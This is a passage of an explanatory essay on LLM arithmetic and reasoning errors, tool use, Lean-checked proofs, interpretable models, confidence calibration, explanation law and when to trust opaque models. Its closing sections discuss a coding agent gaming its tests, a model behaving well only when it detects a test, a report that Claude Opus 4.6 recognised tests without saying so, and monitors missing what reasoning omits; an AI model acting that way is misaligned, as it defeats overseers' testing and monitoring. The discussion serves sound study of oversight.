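Five of the eight models were about as accurate when a tool call had failed as when none had, because the tool returned an error message and the model could try again. A valid but wrong choice, such as the wrong revenue row, produces no error message. Llama did worst because it often made up indicator codes.

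The researchers then removed the arithmetic tools, so the models could retrieve data but had to calculate in text. Accuracy fell, by 10 percentage points for Qwen3 32B. That model got about 26% of the questions wrong without the arithmetic tools and 16% wrong with them. Not all of the remaining 16% are errors of planning or retrieval, since models sometimes calculated in text even when they had the tools and instructions to use them.

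Ferguson and colleagues conclude that external arithmetic functions are still essential. The evidence supports this well for the small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025 that they tested, but stronger models would probably lose less accuracy without them. The prompt also told the models not to round, which makes it harder to calculate an average without tools.

### Training the weakness away

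Developers can also try to fix the model itself. Most mistakes in long sums come from borderline carries or misaligned numbers, and Ni describes training methods relevant to each problem.

To help a model with carries, developers can train it to write numbers backwards, so that 147 + 255 = 402 becomes 741 + 552 = 204. The model then writes the units digit first, and every carry comes from a column it has already added. Ni reports that models trained this way from scratch add almost perfectly. However, the method works only for addition, and other software has to reverse the answer afterwards.

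A network normally receives a signal for each token's position in the text. Abacus embeddings add a signal for each digit's position within its own number, so the network can match units with units and tens with tens. Combined with a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, they let models trained on 20-digit arithmetic handle 100-digit numbers.

Neither method is easy to add to a finished model, because its layers adapted to one vocabulary and one way of marking positions during pretraining. If a developer splits the token "147" into three digits or adds a new position signal, the layers receive inputs that don't suit their weights. Another such change, xVal, gives all numbers the same token and scales that token's vector by the number's value, which suits scientific measurements but not exact digits. Ni estimates that adding xVal would cost about as much as pretraining.

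Fine-tuning on numerical examples can be applied to finished models because it adjusts only the weights, leaving the vocabulary and design unchanged. But Ni warns against expecting it to help with numbers outside the range of the examples. The division between new and finished models isn't absolute, since Yun, Sun and Pavlick retrained only the input table of a finished LLaMA model.

A calculator is cheaper and better than training the model to do the analyst's sums. Training matters more for the parts of numerical reasoning that software can't take over, such as recognising that 0.5 and 50% are the same value.

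### Letting a prover decide

Exact software can also carry out logical deductions, which is what Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine with language models in 2023. Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, describe a system of this kind for insurance claims. It works in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro translates an insurance policy of 20 to 50 pages into logical rules. This happens once per policy, and people can read and correct the rules.
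2. For each claim, a smaller model picks out the people and the facts. For example, "Alice is the sister of Bob" becomes is_sister(ALICE, BOB).
3. A theorem prover, a program that carries out logical deductions, works out whether the policy covers the claim.

Let $T$ be the rules and $\phi$ the facts of the claim. To prove that the policy covers Alice, the prover assumes that it doesn't and looks for a contradiction:

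$$T\cup\{\phi,\ \neg\,\text{covered}(\text{Alice})\}\ \text{has no consistent interpretation}$$

If the prover finds a contradiction, the policy covers her, and the prover lists the rules and facts it used. That list gives the insurer something like the lender's scorecard. If there is no contradiction, the system rejects the claim. A model that overlooks a fact can therefore cause the system to reject a valid claim, even though every logical step is correct.

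| System | Travel claims decided correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5% |
| ATA, automatic rules | 72.9% |
| ATA, rules corrected by hand | 87.2% |
| ATA, corrected rules, weaker model reading the claims | 76.2% |

The corrections added missing clauses, added missing conditions and clarified ambiguous definitions, and each kind raised accuracy by nearly five points. So the automatic translation had left out parts of the contract, and the prover could not detect the omissions. In the last row, the rules and the prover stayed the same, but accuracy fell by 11 points because a weaker model read the claims.

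The comparison is somewhat biased towards ATA, because Peer and Stabinger, who work at the company Otera, corrected its rules themselves, while GPT-5 and Gemini were run without similar help with the policy. The test also used only 130 travel claims, and the data are private. Without corrections, ATA did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on electronics claims (74.0% against 73.1%) and dental claims (88.6% against 91.5%).

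They also describe the system as immune to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in its input. But they concede that an attacker could still change the facts that reach the prover. This seems a large concession, because a dishonest claimant would only need to supply a false fact.

In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop bad facts before the deduction begins. Their system lets the model supply basic facts but not intermediate conclusions, so the model can't supply the answer as a premise. The system also has the model read the text twice and gives no answer if the two readings lead to different results.

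The test used 240 legal questions that take two to four steps, some with a missing link in the middle. The best method without a solver got 87.9% right. Adding a plain solver raised this to 98.8%, or all but three questions. The version with extra checks answered 233 questions, all correctly, and scored 97.1% because it left the other seven unanswered. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the solver, and the checks held back a few answers that might have been wrong.

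Those figures are for one model, K3. DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B did worse with the full system than without it, apparently because both readings often contained the same mistake. On a benchmark of contracts, DeepSeek's two readings agreed on 252 wrong answers. Rechecking the facts against the contract caught only 63 of these, and it also blocked 51 right answers. Li and colleagues say that their certificate covers only the deduction from the accepted facts, so a wrong answer can still pass if the model has misread the source.

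### A proof from an unexplained search

In October 2026 AI settled a much harder question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis said that for some number $c>0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI's model refuted it with a faster algorithm. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, its running time with $m$ conditions is

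$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$.

Nobody can trace how the network arrived at this algorithm, but that isn't necessary for checking it, because OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. Chiatti and colleagues describe the same situation with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The system can't explain why it proposed a particular intermediate result, but Lean guarantees that its proofs are correct.

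Mathematicians have always accepted proofs without asking how their colleagues' brains came up with them. They also like to understand why a theorem is true, and in this case people supplied that explanation separately. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

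Lean checks a proof only against the statement in the file, and someone may have translated the theorem into that statement incorrectly. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats this as a bigger problem than bugs in Lean. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0 in Lean, so a carelessly stated theorem about revenue growth could treat a fall from 92 to 80 as no change.

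Claims about running time are especially awkward to formalize. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a step so obvious that an earlier write-up of the proof didn't mention it, but which is very complicated to state and prove in Lean. The order of "for all" and "there is" also matters. To refute the hypothesis, there has to be one algorithm that is fast for all values of $n$. If the statement in the file were instead that for each $n$ there is a fast algorithm, it would be trivially true, because for a fixed $n$ there are only finitely many lists of distinct conditions, and an algorithm could look up the answer in a stored table. Lean would accept a proof of that statement even though it wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

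So a person has to read the statement. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, did this the day after the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider did not assess whether the proof is correct, and warned against reading too much into the theorem, because the algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger input.

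AI-written Lean code needs further tests, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. For instance, the code could assume something unproved as an axiom, though Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically run such tests on that code. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through. Still, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

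In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority. That's fair, since few people will study the proof themselves. But the authority is a public program that anyone can rerun, and people only need to judge the statement and its definitions rather than the whole proof.

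### When there is nothing to check against

Much of what people ask models can't be put in this form, but a few medical questions can. Li and colleagues tested 1,100 questions in which a model takes values from a patient's record and a program applies a standard formula. With the model Seed, their system answered 78.0% of the questions and got 92.9% of those right. With DeepSeek, it answered 66.6% and got 95.2% of those right. When they sent the unanswered questions back to the same models without the check, overall accuracy was about 90% for both. Even with the check, a value can have the right type and unit and still be wrong, such as a patient's weight from two years ago.

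A program can estimate kidney function from age, weight and a blood test, but it can't verify a model's advice that a frail patient should avoid surgery. No agreed set of rules determines the right answer, and the medical record leaves out much of what matters, including what the patient wants. A theorem prover could show that the advice follows from a hospital's written guideline, but someone would still have to decide whether the guideline suits this patient.

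The analyst has the same difficulty with a forecast that revenue will grow by another 12% next year. Software can confirm that this would bring revenue to $1,555.9 million, but the 12% is an assumption. The analyst can check it against the accounts a year later, but only after using it. When a forecast is a probability, a single outcome is little evidence of whether it was right. If events that a model rates at 70% happen 60% of the time, it typically takes about 80 such forecasts to distinguish the shortfall from chance, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.

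## Do opacity and reasoning errors justify distrust?

When nobody can check a forecast before using it, the analyst has to decide how much to rely on the model that made it. Trust is the user's attitude, and trustworthiness is how well the system does a particular job under particular conditions. An analyst who files a model's figure of 13.0% without checking it trusts too much, and one who redoes 36 + 59 by hand after a frontier model has answered it trusts too little. The same model can be trustworthy for short sums but not for a table with a misaligned column, so whether to distrust a language model depends on the task and the conditions.

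People also want explanations for different purposes, and better accuracy doesn't serve them all equally:

| Purpose of the explanation | Example | Does better accuracy reduce the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | The analyst looks for a wrong denominator | Yes |
| Giving reasons to the person affected | An applicant asks why the lender refused | Hardly |
| Detecting a system that pursues something other than its task | A coding agent games its tests | No, because it can do well in tests and behave differently elsewhere |

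### Readable models or tested ones?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. Rudin thinks these models are usually about as accurate as black boxes on structured data, such as tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and correcting the data led to larger gains.

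Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative that fits in four lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
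2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of both kinds of mistake.

Rudin also warns that an explanation added afterwards can match a model's outputs without describing how the model works. For example, age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has used, so the explanation "because this person is black" could reproduce many of a model's predictions even if the model never uses race. Rudin suggests that the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

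Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version that requires the deployer to prove that no such alternative exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely or never make these decisions. Rudin also proposes a milder rule that would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are.

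Rudin's argument works well for the lender because the relevant facts fit in a table, a scorecard can use them, and standard statistical methods beat Claude Opus 4.6 at this kind of prediction when the model had no tools. The argument is much weaker for a 50-page insurance policy, which a scorecard can't process. Even Rudin's mandate would allow an LLM there. A lender could also use an LLM to extract facts from letters and a scorecard to make the decision. Only the extraction would then be opaque, and a person could check the extracted facts against the letters.

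COMPAS is a slightly misleading comparison for LLMs. Rudin notes that it is opaque because its developer keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if it were published. Anyone can download the weights of Llama or Qwen, but they are still unreadable.

Some medical ethicists reply that medicine has never met such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because a theory of how breast cancer spreads implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, and trials later showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital should choose the most accurate system, test it for each use and keep auditing it.

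Critics have called a preference for readable but less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer that patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with its output. Suppose an opaque system is right 95% of the time and doctors accept everything it says. A readable system is right 92% of the time, but doctors catch half of its mistakes, so the final decisions are right 96% of the time. If doctors catch only a quarter, the figure falls to 94% and the opaque system is better. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often people catch mistakes, which experiments can measure.

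The comparison with drugs suits an LLM that does one narrow job in a fixed version, such as finding a patient's weight in a record. It suits general use less well, because developers replace their models every few months, while a drug such as lithium stays the same. A drug trial also tests one treatment for one condition, whereas people give the same LLM thousands of different jobs in their own words, and its accuracy can depend on the wording.

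### Can users tell which answers to doubt?

If a model's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy, the analyst could check only the figures given with low confidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this on 347,496 responses from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions came from medicine, law, mathematics, general knowledge and finance, including FinQA. They compared the models' stated confidence with the predictions of small separate networks trained to estimate whether a response was right.

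They measured two things. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.30. The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

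| Source of the confidence score | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Wrong answers it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.279 | 0.603 | 14% |
| Network that reads the response | 0.160 | 0.672 | 29% |
| Same, with the structure of the reasoning | 0.148 | 0.670 | 28% |

A confidence score needs to do well on both measures to be useful. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right and it labels every one "70% confident". The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the analyst decide which answers to check.

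Even the best of these scores would fail to flag most wrong answers. However, the models tested were far less capable than the leading ones, and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have cut some reasoning short. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also left out the common method of asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, because it cost too much at that scale. An analyst checking one important figure could still use it, but it won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

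Readers also tend to trust LLM answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of LLM answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

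Readable models don't automatically solve this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict New York apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. This casts doubt on the assumption that readability helps people catch errors, which the 96% figure in the hospital example depends on.

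Wrong numbers from a chatbot can easily go unnoticed. In February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot by having it summarise an earnings report from the clothing company Gap. The engineer Dmitri Brereton later compared the summary with the report and found that Bing had given an operating margin of 5.9% instead of the report's 4.6%. Much newer models still make up numbers in financial work, as some agents did in the FrontierFinance tests.

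Judging by tests, models are improving rapidly at medical calculations. GPT-4 got about half of the calculations right in *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar and colleagues, 2024), a test in which models work out risk scores and doses from patient notes. On a similar set of questions in 2026, two models reached about 90% when a program did the arithmetic. These are all tests or demonstrations. Confirmed cases of a model's arithmetic harming a patient or an investor are much harder to find, and it isn't clear whether they are rare or just rarely traced and reported.

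### When is a check worth its cost?

An error rate alone doesn't tell the analyst whether to check. Let $p$ be the chance of a mistake, $L$ the loss it causes, $c$ the cost of a check and $d$ the share of mistakes that the check catches. Then the expected costs are

$$\text{unchecked}=pL,\qquad \text{checked}=c+(1-d)\,pL$$

Suppose the model gets 0.5% of figures wrong and a check costs $5. Correcting a published filing costs $20,000, while a mistake in a rough internal note costs $50.

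| Use | Unchecked | A check that catches 90% | A check that catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure in a filing | $100.00 | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| Figure in an internal note | $0.25 | $5.03 | $5.18 |

The analyst should check the filing and not the note, although the model is equally opaque and accurate in both cases. The last column is for a reviewer who usually accepts a fluent explanation. This reviewer costs as much as the careful one but removes much less of the risk.

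Checking pays as long as $p$ is above $c/(dL)$. For the filing and the better check, that threshold is 5/18,000, or about one mistake in 3,600 figures. A model that makes mistakes less often than that would not be worth checking, at least if these are the only costs. But to be 95% confident that its model is that good, the company would have to test about 10,800 representative figures without finding a mistake. If a mistake could cost $1 million, it would have to test about 540,000.

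### Reasons for the person affected

An applicant who is refused a loan can't learn why from the lender's error rate. If 1% of refusals are mistakes, the applicant still has to find out whether theirs is one of them. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without an explanation. But a survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and didn't show them to users.

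US lenders have had to give reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible agency, took the position that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse. A lender that asks an LLM to justify "Decline" therefore takes a legal risk, because the model's written reasons may leave out what influenced the answer.

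The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests.

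The lender could produce that sort of explanation by deleting the missed payment and running the LLM again. Rudin is sceptical of such explanations, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. For example, some applicants could reduce a debt by $1,000 more easily than others.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties, but some don't apply yet. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions that include the system's level of accuracy, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the wording reproduced in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of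 Individual Decision-Making* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems:

| Provision | Covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
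| Article 86 | Most Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The amendment did not change when Article 86 takes effect, but the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amended Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. So it is unclear whether a refused applicant could use Article 86 today.

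The exact meaning of "sufficiently transparent" isn't settled either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has come out, and it concerns quality management.

None of these laws goes as far as Rudin's mandate. A lender can meet them with a faithful explanation of each decision, even if nobody understands the whole model. For LLMs, explaining a decision faithfully may not be much easier than understanding the whole model, since it requires knowing which factors affected the decision.

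### Errors shrink, but opacity remains

Reasoning errors and opacity change differently as models improve, though they are often treated as one problem. Anyone with a set of questions and the right answers can measure errors. Many kinds are becoming rarer, although newer models are sometimes worse at simple tasks such as counting letters. A person who distrusts a model because of its errors should therefore be willing to measure them again for each new model, and to change their mind if the results improve.

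Greater accuracy does not by itself make a model easier to understand. Interpretability tools are improving but still leave large gaps, and better models can sometimes be harder to understand because they need to write down fewer of their steps.

For routine calculations, tested reliability seems to be enough reason to trust a model. If a model has got 10,800 representative figures right in a row, an explanation of each one would add very little. Similarly, passengers don't ask how a pilot's brain works, and mathematicians can accept a machine-checked proof without knowing how a network found it.

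Trust based on test results depends on the tests resembling real use. If a company changes its file format, the tests may no longer do so, and even an ordinary program can then fail. A more capable system may also be able to tell when it is being tested, which a drug in a clinical trial cannot do. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seems to have recognised a test without mentioning it.

Consider two systems. System H does what its users ask at all times, while system C does so only when it detects a test. By Bayes' rule,

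$$\frac{P(H\mid\text{passes})}{P(C\mid\text{passes})}=\frac{P(H)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(\text{passes}\mid H)}{P(\text{passes}\mid C)}$$

If C recognises every test, both systems always pass, so the last fraction is 1. Someone who began by thinking H was 99 times as likely as C should still think so after 10,800 passed tests.

This is a worst case. If C fails to recognise one test in 1,000 and misbehaves visibly each time, its chance of passing all 10,800 is about 1 in 50,000, so a perfect record would be strong evidence for H. Testing can therefore work even here, provided that some tests are indistinguishable from real use and that misbehaviour leaves a visible trace. Where developers can't be sure of either, examining the network's internals could supply evidence that more tests of the same kind wouldn't.

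Opacity also matters more when a system acts alone. An analyst who reads a growth figure before using it may catch a mistake, but no one checks each payment when an agent pays invoices overnight. Companies are likely to give better agents more authority, so expected losses can grow even as errors become rarer. Suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per payment, while the company raises the amount at risk in each payment from $1,000 to $1 million. The expected loss per payment then rises from $10 to $1,000.

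The company can limit the harm the agent does even if nobody can explain its outputs. It can cap payments, delay large ones, require a second signature and keep a log that lets staff reverse mistakes. These measures reduce the loss from accidents and deliberate misbehaviour. They also take away some of the benefit of letting the agent work alone, and a monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning can miss what the reasoning leaves out.

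An analyst who has recalculated a model's growth rate has little reason to reject it because the model is opaque. Opacity does justify limiting what a capable system may do without review. Before a company lets a model file its accounts unsupervised, it needs evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is checking, and a long record of correct percentages doesn't provide that.
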